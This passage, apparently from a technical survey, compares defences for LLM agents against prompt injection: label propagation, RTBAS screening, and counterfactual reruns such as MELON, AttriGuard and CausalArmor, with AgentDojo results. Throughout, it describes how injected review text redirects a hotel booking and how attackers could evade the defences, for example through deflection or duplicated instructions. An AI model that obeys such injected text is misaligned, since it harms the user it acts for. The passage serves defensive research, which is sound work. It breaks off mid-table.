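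The third experiment, which most closely resembled an agent at work, used a tolerance of 0.2 and 40 handwritten conversations in which an assistant searches the web, email or a calendar and gets results of mixed integrity. In one, a user asks for the population of New York City. A high-integrity result gives 8.4 million and a low-integrity one gives around 8 million. The assistant answers 8.4 million. The first result supports this answer by itself, so the label can improve. The label could improve in this way in 20 of the conversations, while in the other 20 the answer needed the low-integrity source.

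| Llama-2 size | Method | Improvable labels corrected | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Label search | 17 of 20 (85%) | 5.6% |
| 7B | Introspection | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0% |
| 70B | Label search | 19 of 20 (95%) | 9.5% |
| 70B | Introspection | 16 of 20 (80%) | 11.1% |

Siddiqui and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that their method assigns a more permissive label "over the baseline" in more than 85% of cases. That is the percentage of the 20 improvable conversations in which the method improved on conservative propagation. The same abstract describes introspection as the baseline, but the margin over introspection was eight conversations with the smaller model and three with the larger one, and a margin of three out of 20 could easily be chance.

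Only this third experiment tested the search on the model's own outputs. In the other two, the search scored the dataset's reference answer, because the correct label is known only for that answer. When the experimenters used reference answers for the agent conversations too, the search corrected all 20 labels with both models. Almost all the errors with the model's own answers came from conversations in which Llama-2 had failed to answer the question even with the full context. A more capable model would presumably make fewer such errors.

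They also used ROUGE-L to check whether regeneration made the answers worse. ROUGE-L scores a text from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference. In the improvable conversations, the regenerated answers scored only slightly higher than the originals, by 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger. In the conversations that needed the low-integrity source, answering without it lowered the score by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger.

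The average score also rose from 0.77 to 0.85 for the smaller model and from 0.82 to 0.90 for the larger, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropping documents sometimes improves an answer. But the gains within the improvable conversations are much smaller than these increases, so the two averages probably cover different sets of conversations. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure for tool calls, because a call that books the wrong hotel can match the correct call in every word except the hotel's name.

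These figures are out of date because Llama-2 is several generations old. Current models are better at answering questions and probably at ignoring distractions too. Xu and colleagues tested seven related methods on newer open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma, but did not test the label search. Costa and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the label search, write that their agent framework can accommodate it but leave it out for simplicity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still describes label propagation through language models as an open problem in 2026, and treats conservative propagation as the only option for now.

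### Choosing the tolerance

The best value of the tolerance λ depends on the task. Siddiqui and colleagues tried twelve values from 0 to 1 on the first two datasets. The news questions needed a much higher tolerance than the personal records, which the researchers attributed to the answers being harder. A social security number is either in the context or not, whereas a sentence about a news story has many reasonable wordings, and its perplexity shifts with small changes in the context. The two model sizes behaved similarly, though the larger one also worked well at lower tolerances.

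A developer therefore needs examples from the intended task, with known correct labels, to set λ. Even then, λ limits how much perplexity can worsen, not how often the search drops a document that mattered. The hotel calculation suggests that, even at a fixed tolerance such as 0.2, this frequency will vary with the length of the output.

### What the reruns cost

The number of tests depends on the shape of the lattice. The table gives the largest number of subcontexts the search might have to score, not counting the original call and the final regeneration.

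| Labels present in the context | Example | Most subcontexts to score |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Trusted and untrusted | 1 |
| A chain of k labels | Public, internal, secret | k − 1 |
| Two pairs combined | (T, L), (U, L), (T, H), (U, H) | 3 |
| A separate label for each of n documents | The personal records, n = 14 | 2ⁿ − 1 = 16,383 |

The search considers only labels that the documents in the context can produce. A lattice of timestamps is infinite, for example, but a context with five documents contains at most five timestamps. When the labels form a chain, the search also stops at the first failure, so it rarely needs all k − 1 tests. For an agent that distinguishes only trusted from untrusted text, the procedure takes three model runs instead of one.

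The scoring run takes less computation than the other two because the output already exists and the model only has to compute its probability. Developers can reduce the computation further by putting the most permissive documents first in the prompt. If the labels form a chain, each subcontext is then the full prompt with some documents cut off the end. Serving software can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, so the model doesn't have to process the remaining documents again. The system can also stop scoring as soon as the running total shows that the label will fail.

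The need for token probabilities is a harder constraint. Siddiqui and colleagues write that their approach also works with proprietary models available only through an API, but Xu and colleagues point out that many applications call closed models that do not expose logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities. For such a model, a developer would need a different measure of utility or a second, open model for scoring.

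Siddiqui and colleagues also describe a variant for systems with many labels, based on an existing design called a k-nearest-neighbours language model. This design keeps the documents out of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the prompt alone, and a separate lookup finds places in the documents where the preceding text was similar and notes which token came next. The final prediction is a weighted average:

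p(y | x, C) = γ · p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) · p_LM(y | x),

where γ sets how much weight the documents get. Removing a document affects only the first term, which the system can recompute from a stored table without running the model. The search can therefore test any number of subcontexts for the price of one extra model call. The drawback is that the application has to use this architecture, whereas the agents described so far put the retrieved text directly into the prompt.

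### When the required label is known in advance

Some applications don't need the search. If a developer knows that an output has to be public, the system can retrieve only public documents and run the model once. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend this when the required label is known beforehand.

In the hotel case, the application can't determine that the assistant will make a booking until it has the first output. The booking tool's policy then requires the trusted label. Since there are only two labels, the application doesn't need to search for one and can go straight to regenerating the output. Running the tolerance test as well would measure how much the reviews influenced the first version.

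The search is more useful when nobody knows yet where an output will go. Siddiqui and colleagues give the examples of an email that its recipients may forward and a cache that reuses stored answers for later questions. A cached answer labelled public can serve everyone who asks, rather than only the few people cleared to read it if it were labelled secret.

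## How does RTBAS screen an agent's history before each action?

Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System) at Carnegie Mellon University in early 2025. It estimates influence before the agent acts, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues' label search starts from a finished output and tests whether fewer documents would have supported it. In RTBAS, a screener picks the parts of the history that matter for the next step, and the agent then writes that step without seeing anything labelled more restrictively than those parts.

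Zhong and colleagues object to the number of extra model calls the label search needs, which they put at 16 to 64 for a lattice with four to six levels. These figures are 2⁴ and 2⁶, which is about right for four to six unrelated labels but far too high for a chain. Their stronger objection is that the label search ends with a labelled answer, and Siddiqui and colleagues do not specify how labels pass through tool calls or when to ask the user for permission.

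### One pass through the loop

The application divides the history into non-overlapping regions, each with an integrity label and a confidentiality label. A region can be a whole message or part of one. In an email, for example, a developer might mark the subject and body as untrusted but the sender's address as trusted, because the address must follow a strict format.

RTBAS treats a region without a label as trusted and public, the opposite of the default in the label search. If a developer forgets to label the review page, RTBAS therefore does not protect against it.

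Each pass has six steps:

1. The screener marks each region as relevant or irrelevant to the next action.
2. The application joins the labels of the relevant regions to get a label ℓ.
3. It keeps every region whose label is ℓ or more permissive and replaces the others with a blank placeholder.
4. The model reads this redacted history and writes one or more tool calls.
5. For each call t, the application checks whether ℓ ⊑ P(t), where P(t) is the most restrictive label that the tool policy accepts. If the check passes, the tool runs. If it fails, the application asks the user, and skips the call if the user refuses.
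6. The application adds the tool's result to the history with the label ℓ ⊔ ℓₜ, where ℓₜ is the label that belongs to the tool's own output.

Suppose the assistant has read the travel page and a review page that contains an injected instruction to book the Grand. The table shows what happens to the booking in one pass, depending on which regions the screener picks.

| Step | Request and travel page picked | Reviews picked as well |
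|---|---|---|
| Label ℓ | Trusted | Untrusted |
| What the model can read | The request and the travel page | All three items |
| The call it writes | Book the Harbour | Book the Grand, if it obeys the injection |
| Policy check | Passes | Fails, so the user has to confirm |
| Label on the tool's reply | Trusted | Untrusted, if the user approves |

In the middle column, the attack fails without interruption because the model never reads the instruction, whereas conservative propagation would have stopped the booking. In the right-hand column, RTBAS behaves like conservative propagation with a confirmation request. Zhong and colleagues accept this for tasks that need untrusted text. Their example is a user who asks the assistant to look up a cake recipe online and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a web page, so the user decides whether the purchase goes ahead.

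The user's approval covers only that call. The tool's reply still carries the untrusted label, so a later action that depends on it needs another approval.

Step 6 includes ℓ because the result of a call also depends on why the agent made it. If a review persuades the assistant to look up a particular page on the company's site, the result gets the untrusted label because a stranger chose the page, even though the page's text is trustworthy.

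Data can still lose its label when it passes through a tool. Suppose one tool is allowed to send messages containing private data and another returns sent messages with the label "public". The assistant could send a private memo to the user's own account, read it back and treat it as public. Zhong and colleagues leave it to developers to ensure that no pair of tools allows this.

### One relevant page brings back the others

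RTBAS redacts regions by label, so when the screener selects one region, many others can stay visible too. Suppose the user wants the hotel for the night of a conference, and the date is on the conference's public website. The screener correctly selects that website, which is untrusted. This makes ℓ untrusted, so step 3 keeps every untrusted region, including the review page with the injected instruction. The model can then read the instruction, even though the screener marked the reviews as irrelevant.

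The policy check still catches the resulting call and sends it to the user for confirmation. But a correct booking would also have needed confirmation, because it depends on the conference website too. The request therefore doesn't indicate an attack, and the user will notice the wrong hotel only if they read its name.

Finer labels would help here. Zhong and colleagues mention a lattice in which an integrity label lists the sources that influenced a piece of data, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. In the conference example, ℓ would contain the conference website but not the review site, so the reviews would stay hidden. But the developer would have to decide which sources each tool may depend on. Finer labels also would not protect against an instruction planted on the conference website itself, unless the developer split that page into regions with different labels.

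*ATrust* (2026) describes a system that admits only the parts of a tool result that the task needs. An injected instruction usually serves some other goal, so the system should leave it out. To do this, the system has to separate the conference date from an instruction on the same page by relevance. RTBAS does not attempt this within a region.

The same redaction rule makes many screener mistakes harmless. If the screener overlooks the travel page, nothing changes, because the page is trusted and stays visible under any ℓ. Once it has picked one untrusted page, mistakes about other untrusted pages have no effect. With two labels, the result depends only on whether the screener picks any untrusted region.

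### The reply to the user

After the tool calls, the application screens the history again for the agent's reply to the user, and this second screening determines the reply's label. The algorithm in the RTBAS paper appears to contain a misprint here. One line produces the redacted history, but the next passes the full history to the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhong and colleagues define the reply function as taking redacted messages.

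Copying the algorithm as printed would introduce a security hole, because it only relabels the model's response, whereas the rest of RTBAS regenerates the output. Suppose the user asks which hotel to book, and the screener picks only the request and the travel page. The model has still read the whole history, including a review that tells it to recommend the Grand, and it does so. The application labels this recommendation trusted and adds it to the history. When the user replies "book it", the assistant can book the Grand using only trusted regions, so the policy check passes.

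### A judge model as screener

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a judge, a language model that receives the history with a numbered marker at the start and end of each region. Its instructions appear before and after the history because a model can lose track of instructions in a long text. The judge has to answer by calling a function that accepts a list of region numbers, so its answer is in a form the application can use.

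The judge runs before the agent writes anything, so it has to predict which regions the next step will need. It reads the whole history, including any injected instructions. In the hotel case, a judge that ignores the injection picks the request and the travel page, and the assistant books the Harbour.

### An attention screener

The other screener uses a draft of the agent's next message, which the agent writes from the full history. A small open model then processes the history and the draft together, and the screener measures how strongly each part of the history contributed to that model's prediction of the draft. The screener needs the small model because companies do not publish the internal calculations of models such as GPT-4o.

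A transformer contains many attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier token when it processes a new one. Write a for the weight that head h in layer l gives to input token i when the model predicts output token o. Write L for the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds that output token. The score for the pair of tokens is

score(i, o) = Σ |a × ∂L/∂a|, summed over all heads h and layers l.

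The derivative is needed because a head can attend to a word without affecting the output. Changing the weight would then hardly change the loss, so the product is close to zero. The sum approximates how much the loss would change if token i were missing.

Zhong and colleagues first tried the scores on 3,424 pairs of tool calls and possible sources for their arguments, using OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model. They scored each source by dividing its highest token score by the highest token score in the whole input. Of the unrelated pairs, 74–86% scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of the related pairs when GPT-4o had written the calls and 44% when Claude had. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss almost half of the real dependencies in Claude's calls.

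The final screener uses more information about each region: its share of the total score, the same share adjusted for length, and four percentiles of its token scores. A region with 10% of the tokens and 30% of the score has a share of 0.3 and a length-adjusted share of 3. The 99th percentile can reveal a page from which the model used only a word or two, such as a hotel's name.

These numbers go into a two-layer LSTM, a small neural network that processes the regions in order and carries information from one to the next. It outputs "relevant" or "irrelevant" for each region. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 labelled cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks also used in their main test. It was right 85% of the time on its training data and 81% on held-out data. In 2026, Xu and colleagues retrained this kind of screener on their own data. The screener scored 73–74 out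 of 100, compared with 81–87 for their tool.

The two screeners treat a successful injection differently. If the agent's draft books the Grand, the draft depends on the review, so an accurate attention screener will pick the review page. The agent then writes the second version of the message from a history that still contains the instruction, and the application has to block the booking or ask the user. In 2,416 labelled examples, Zhong and colleagues observed that when the agent followed an injected instruction, the attention scores moved from the user's request towards the tool result that contained it. The attention screener therefore detects the attack, while a judge that ignores the injection removes it and lets the task continue.

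### The AgentDojo results

AgentDojo simulates four applications and combines each user task with several injected instructions, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker.

| Suite | User tasks | Injections per task | Attack cases | Untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Notes on outside transactions |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Hotel and restaurant reviews |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Outside messages and web pages |
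| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Outside documents in a cloud drive |

The attack cases add up to 629. The user tasks add up to 97, although Zhong and colleagues write 79 in their text. The 79 is probably a mistake, since *SecureClaw* (2026) also counts 97 tasks without attacks and 629 with them.

The experimenters labelled text from outside sources as untrusted and required a trusted label for tools with serious side effects, such as sending money or booking a hotel. GPT-4o ran the agent and served as the judge. For the attention screener, they replaced OPT-125m with a larger open model, Phi-3-Mini.

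No user took part in the test. When a call violated the policy, the application skipped it, as if the user had refused. The test may understate usefulness, because a real user would approve some of these calls and the agent would then complete more tasks. It may also overstate security, because a real user might approve an attacker's call.

Under these conditions, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. This result depends more on the labels and the policy than on the screener, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can reduce usefulness but cannot compromise security. Their abstract makes the slightly stronger claim that RTBAS prevents all targeted attacks. But in one workspace case, text containing a possible injection was labelled trusted because the user had written it, and RTBAS did not track it.

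Utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, fell by these amounts compared with an undefended agent:

| Condition | Judge screener | Attention screener |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 7.4% |
| Under attack | Less than 1% | 3% |

The abstract gives a single loss figure of 2% under attack, which may be an average across the two screeners. It is unclear whether the losses are percentage points or percentages of the undefended agent's score.

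The loss is smaller under attack partly because attacks make the undefended agent worse. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 71% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 55% with them, averaged over the four suites. An agent that follows an injected instruction often fails to finish the user's task. RTBAS can prevent some of these failures by hiding the instruction, which partly makes up for the tasks RTBAS blocks. The figures without attacks are therefore a better guide to how much the screening reduces task completion in everyday use.

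Most of that loss came from Slack. Without attacks, the agent completed 22% of the Slack tasks with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. In the *DRIFT* experiments, the undefended agent completed 81%. Slack has 21 of the 97 tasks, so a fall from 81% to 22% there would lower the overall score by about 13 percentage points, more than the total loss that Zhong and colleagues report. In the travel and workspace suites, RTBAS did about 5% better than no defence.

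In many Slack tasks, the agent must read an outside website and act on it, for example by posting a summary to a channel. The summary depends on the website, so the untrusted label is correct and even a better screener would keep it. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without confirmation, since a summary could carry an injected instruction into a channel that other people and agents trust. RTBAS still completed more Slack tasks than either conservative propagation or a baseline that hid all untrusted text.

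The RTBAS paper also compares its method with AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a model reads the user's request and removes the tools that the task does not need. Without attacks, the filter slightly improved utility, perhaps because choosing the tools made the agent plan. But it cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. If the user asks the assistant to book a hotel, the booking tool must stay available, so instructions injected into a review can still make the assistant book the Grand.

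These results are all from early 2025, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. *guardscope* (2026) still includes RTBAS in its survey of access-control systems for agents, but the later test by Xu and colleagues covers only the attention screener, not the full loop with redaction and policy checks.

### Accidental leaks of private data

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 test cases about confidentiality, in which an assistant might reveal private data even with no attacker involved. The cases cover payments on Venmo (12), flight bookings (12) and shopping on Amazon (13). Each begins with an earlier conversation that may contain private data, such as a passport number, followed by a new request. The experimenters decided by hand which tool calls needed a confirmation.

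The RTBAS paper reports false-positive and false-negative rates but swaps their definitions. It defines a false positive as a leak that the system fails to detect. But in its results, asking the user to confirm every call has a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of zero, which makes sense only if a false positive is an unnecessary confirmation. The table below uses that reading and converts the rates into numbers of cases.

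| Method | Unnecessary confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Ask about every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS with the judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

A missed confirmation does not necessarily leak data. When the application hides all private data, its 19 misses are cases such as a flight booking attempted without the credit card number it needs. The same happens under RTBAS if the screener overlooks a private region, because the application then redacts that region. The data stays private, but the booking fails and the user may not find out why.

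The judge outperformed the attention screener by three cases, too few to show which is better. Both ask far fewer unnecessary questions than a system that asks every time, as OpenAI's GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) did then.

If the user refused every request for confirmation, the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the judge and 43% with the attention screener, compared with 35% when the application hid all private data. An agent that asked about every call completed none of the tasks in the worst case and 91% if the user always agreed. In the Venmo cases, where most tasks involve private data, the agent completed 83% of the tasks with the judge and 75% with the attention screener if the user always agreed. An agent that asked about every call also completed 83%.

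Another test checked whether a tool call carried exactly the right categories of private data. This matters when a user is willing to give an airline their credit card number but not their social security number.

| Method | Exactly correct labels |
|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 22.3% |
| Attach every category | 56.7% |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 57.3% |
| RTBAS with the judge | 70.0% |

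Both RTBAS columns in the original table are labelled with the judge's name, but the accompanying text attributes the higher figure to the judge. By this measure, the attention screener was hardly better than attaching every category. The judge was clearly better, but still attached the wrong set of labels to three calls in ten. Some of those sets included unnecessary categories, which would have caused needless refusals. Others left out a category, so the agent would have worked without data it needed.

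### Twice the price

Zhong and colleagues measured the cost on the banking tasks, where an average case contains about nine messages.

| Method | Price per task | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $0.015 | 4.4 s | 2,710 |
| Tool filter | $0.009 | 4.9 s | 1,505 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | $0.028 | 8.7 s | 5,049 |
| RTBAS with the judge | $0.032 | 9.7 s | 5,852 |

RTBAS roughly doubled all three. With the attention screener, the agent writes every message twice, once as a draft and once from the redacted history. With the judge, it writes each message once, but another model has to read the history first. The tool filter adds less overhead because it runs once per user request and shortens the list of tools the agent has to read.

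The dollar amounts reflect OpenAI's prices in early 2025, so the ratios are more useful, though they may not hold for other tasks. Slack cases average about 16 messages, and the judge rereads a growing history before each one.

A smaller model could write the draft for the attention screener, because the user never sees the draft. The smaller model would have to choose the same action as the main agent, or the screener would measure the influences on a different action. Zhong and colleagues also suggest using a smaller model as the judge, but in their early experiments small local models struggled to screen histories across different kinds of task. They expect training on the intended task to help.

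## What do counterfactual reruns reveal about an agent's action?

The label search deletes documents by label and checks whether the rest still support the output. Other methods delete or replace one document at a time to explain which sources an output came from. Methods built to stop prompt injection hide the user's request or rewrite the retrieved text, then check whether the agent would still make the same tool call. None of these other methods was designed to choose a label, and a result that is good enough to catch an attack can still give the wrong label.

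### Removing one document at a time

Leave-one-out removal applies the deletion test to each document in turn. If y is the recorded output, C the context and dᵢ one of its documents, then

score(i) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without dᵢ).

A score near zero means y is about as likely without the document. Scoring n documents takes n + 1 passes through the model, one with the full context and one for each deletion.

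Suppose the assistant has read the travel page, which recommends the Harbour, and two review pages, each with a planted instruction to book the Grand. It books the Grand. The table gives illustrative probabilities of that booking in every possible context.

| | No reviews | Either review alone | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the travel page | 1% | 80% | 90% |
| Without the travel page | 5% | 90% | 95% |

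Deleting one review lowers the probability of the attacker's booking from 90% to 80%, a score of ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12. Deleting the travel page raises it to 95%, a score of −0.05. A designer who ignored scores below 0.2 would treat all three documents as having no influence and label the attacker's booking as trusted. Deleting both reviews together lowers the probability to 1%, a score of ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50.

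### Random removals and a linear model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random groups of sources instead. Each source, usually a sentence, has an even chance of staying in the context. After each random removal, they measure the probability of the original output and fit a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it was removed. The weight wᵢ is the source's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This suits the problem because most statements depend on only a few sentences.

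The designer can therefore choose the number of passes. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 99. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 to 256 removals with two small open models on question answering and news summaries, and even 32 matched or beat leave-one-out. When a prompt injection had changed the model's answer, the method ranked the injected text as the top source more than 95% of the time.

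Fitting the linear model to all eight contexts in the hotel example, without the LASSO penalty, gives each review a weight of 3.17 and the travel page −1.00, so both reviews now stand out. But a linear model can't represent "either review is enough", so it predicts that deleting one review would cut the probability of the booking to 52%, when the true figure is 80%.

An attacker can exploit this by planting more copies of the instruction. If ten pages carry it and any one of them is enough to cause the booking, a random removal deletes all ten once in 1,024 tries, so a set of 32 removals has about a 3% chance of including such a case. Otherwise the booking stays likely throughout, and the regression can't show that the pages matter.

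### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a document's effect over every order in which the documents could have entered the context. Writing v(S) for the log-probability of y when the context contains only the set S,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with dᵢ) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out dᵢ. In the hotel example, the three methods give these scores:

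| Document | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel page | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.59 |
| First review page | 0.12 | 3.17 | 1.74 |
| Second review page | 0.12 | 3.17 | 1.74 |

The linear fit uses a different scale, so its numbers can be compared only within their own column. The Shapley scores add up to 2.89, the difference in log-probability between the full context (90%) and an empty one (5%). Because this total is fixed, ten interchangeable copies of the instruction would each get a tenth of the credit, and a fixed cut-off could miss all of them.

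Computing exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ passes, which is eight here and over a million for 20 documents. Designers can instead sample m random orders, which takes about m × n passes.

With only two labels, the application can delete every untrusted document at once instead of scoring each one. Individual scores are more useful when every source has its own label, or when an auditor wants to know which page to investigate.

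### Replacing a document

Deleting an input can also create a context that the model would not normally encounter. If the agent's history contains a request for the review page but no result, the model may request the page again instead of making the booking, even if the reviews did not influence the original booking.

Replacement avoids the gap by putting another text in the document's place. Averaged over m replacements, the score is

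score(i) = log p(y | C) − (1/m) Σⱼ log p(y | C with dᵢ replaced by rⱼ),

which takes n × m + 1 passes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text but mention a placeholder as an alternative. The difficulty is choosing a replacement with no influence of its own. A bland review that praises the Harbour would make the Grand less likely, and the original page would look more influential than it was.

### MELON: hiding the user's request

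*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the test by keeping the retrieved text and hiding the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool call, *MELON* attributes the call to instructions in the retrieved text.

Before each tool call, MELON runs the model a second time. This masked run includes all the tool results so far, joined into one text, but none of the agent's earlier actions. MELON also replaces the user's request with a neutral task, which is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The masked run should produce the attacker's tool call if a web page contains an injected instruction, and only a summary if the page is ordinary.

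MELON stores every call from the masked runs, because the original and masked runs often act at different times. The original agent may finish some of the user's work before it follows the attacker's instructions, while the masked run has no other task. MELON then converts each call into a short description and uses an embedding model to compare the descriptions' meanings. If a call in the original run has a similarity above 0.8 with any stored call, MELON stops the agent.

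Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four kinds of injection. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Measure | No defence | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, average of four kinds | 16.1% | 0.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, strongest kind | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| User tasks completed under the strongest attack | 54.1% | 32.9% |

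The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. The attack success rate also depends on how the user's request is masked and which outputs are compared. When the experimenters deleted the request instead of replacing it, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 1.0% to 2.7%, because the model tended to treat the earlier tool results as examples and invent similar calls. When they compared the agent's whole message instead of only its tool calls, the rate rose to 17.3%.

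In 48 of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, the attacker needed only text, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the original agent already had information that the masked run fetched again, so the two runs' calls differed.

The "provable" in the paper's title refers to a version that averages the results over many neutral tasks. If the average similarity is 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for normal calls, with a cut-off of 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error rate with n tasks to e^(−0.08n). For 100 tasks this is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ (the paper gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴). But the bound assumes that attacks score above the cut-off on average. An injection that acts only when the user's real request is present would score low however many neutral tasks were used.

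### How MELON did in later tests

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later ran MELON on AgentDojo with a partly different set of attacks and found a much less favourable result for Llama-3.3-70B. With MELON, 10.5% of attacks on that model succeeded, compared with 15.5% without a defence. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.3% for MELON with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 0.3% of attacks succeeded against MELON in the later test.

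In a test on newly generated attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 20% of attacks succeeded with MELON and 17.5% succeeded without any defence. Every success rate in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that there were 40 cases and that the two results differ by one attack, so MELON probably had no effect there. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers who optimised their text against MELON succeeded 76% of the time.

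*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds attacks from three existing benchmarks of agent ability and tests MELON and several other defences against them. None was consistently both secure and useful. The paper also distinguishes action injection, where the attacker adds a new action, such as emailing a password, from action deflection, where the attacker changes an action the user asked for, such as by redirecting a payment.

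MELON may miss deflection. In the hotel case, the review might contain only "book the Grand instead". The dates and the guest's name come from the user's request, so the masked run, which lacks that request, may be unable to make the booking. MELON would then find no match, even though the review changed the hotel.

### AttriGuard: rewriting the retrieved text

He and colleagues keep the user's request and weaken the retrieved text. Ideally, they would measure how much more likely a tool call c is with the original text than with a version H⁰ of the history that contains the same facts but no longer steers the agent:

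control effect = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰).

Closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether an equivalent call appears when the model runs again on rewritten text. The test has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites each new tool result. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and changes direct address into the third person, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
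2. The agent chooses its next action again, using the rewritten results and its own original list of past actions. Keeping the past actions prevents small differences in planning from building up over several steps.
3. AttriGuard looks for the proposed call among the new ones. A call with identical arguments passes. If only the tool's name matches, a judge model decides whether the proposed call still fits the user's task. If no call uses the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the proposed one.

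The agent runs approved calls in their original form, so it can still use details that the rewriting might have damaged. When the agent worked directly from the rewritten text, the share of tasks it completed in runs with no attack fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed kinds of attack to zero with both models in the main comparison. Without attacks, task completion rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. The defended agent took about three times as long as an undefended one. The rewriting had to be fairly strong, since in a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks still succeeded when AttriGuard only converted code-like structures into sentences.

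### CausalArmor: comparing a document with the request

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) returns to leave-one-out removal but compares each untrusted tool result with the user's request. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, CausalArmor scores the request and each of these results. At its default setting, it flags a result if deleting it would lower the action's probability more than deleting the request would.

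The method takes n + 2 passes for n untrusted results. A smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, runs them all in one batch, so the method also works for agents built on closed models. It loses some accuracy this way, since *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that scores from smaller stand-in models match the original model's less closely. Kim and colleagues found that the method stopped nearly all attacks when the stand-in had more than 12 billion parameters.

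If CausalArmor flags a result, another model removes any instructions from it, and the agent chooses its action again. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged result. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, because the agent sometimes followed a plan it had already copied into its reasoning. Any deletion test on a long agent run has the same problem. If the assistant has already written "I need to book the Grand", deleting the review page does not remove the page's influence.

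| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CausalArmor | Highest attack success, no defence | Highest attack success, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 32.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4% | 82.5% | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

These are AgentDojo results. The task figures are for runs without attacks, and the attack figures are the highest among three kinds of injection. CausalArmor added only 22–30% to the running time without attacks, because it does the slow rewriting only after flagging something. But task completion fell by six or seven percentage points for the two stronger models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that utility is close to an undefended agent's.

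Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several documents so that none stands out, and they leave tests on groups of documents to future work. They argue that spreading influence is difficult because most injections need one decisive instruction. But the two review pages in the hotel example suggest that an attacker could more easily do this by repeating the decisive instruction in several documents.

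Deflection may be a problem here too. Without the user's request, the assistant would probably not book any hotel, so the request could score higher than a review that changed only the hotel's name in the booking call. Scoring the name separately from the rest of the call would make the review's effect easier to detect.

### When the second run differs by chance

MELON and AttriGuard compare freshly written tool calls, which can differ even when the context is the same. He and colleagues turned off random sampling and still got occasional differences, mainly because providers may send requests to different versions of a model or to different hardware. The methods that score a recorded output avoid this source of error because the model doesn't write anything new.

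These differences add up over a long task. If each legitimate call has a 98% chance of passing, a task with 18 calls has a 70% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and AttriGuard reduced completion on them by about 20% with Llama-3.3-70B. Matching calls less strictly reduces wrongful blocks but makes it easier for an attacker to change an argument.

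A single rerun can't distinguish a call that the agent would make 60% of the time from one it would make 95% of the time. More reruns would give a better estimate, but estimating the probability to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 runs, which is far too many to do before every action.

### Catching an attack and choosing a label

A call that passes MELON or AttriGuard can still depend on untrusted text. The table shows the expected results for the four versions of the hotel booking. The correct labels come from the deletion test, assuming that the assistant in the yes-or-no case would not book without reviews.

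| Version | Correct label | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reviews | Trusted | Allows | Allows |
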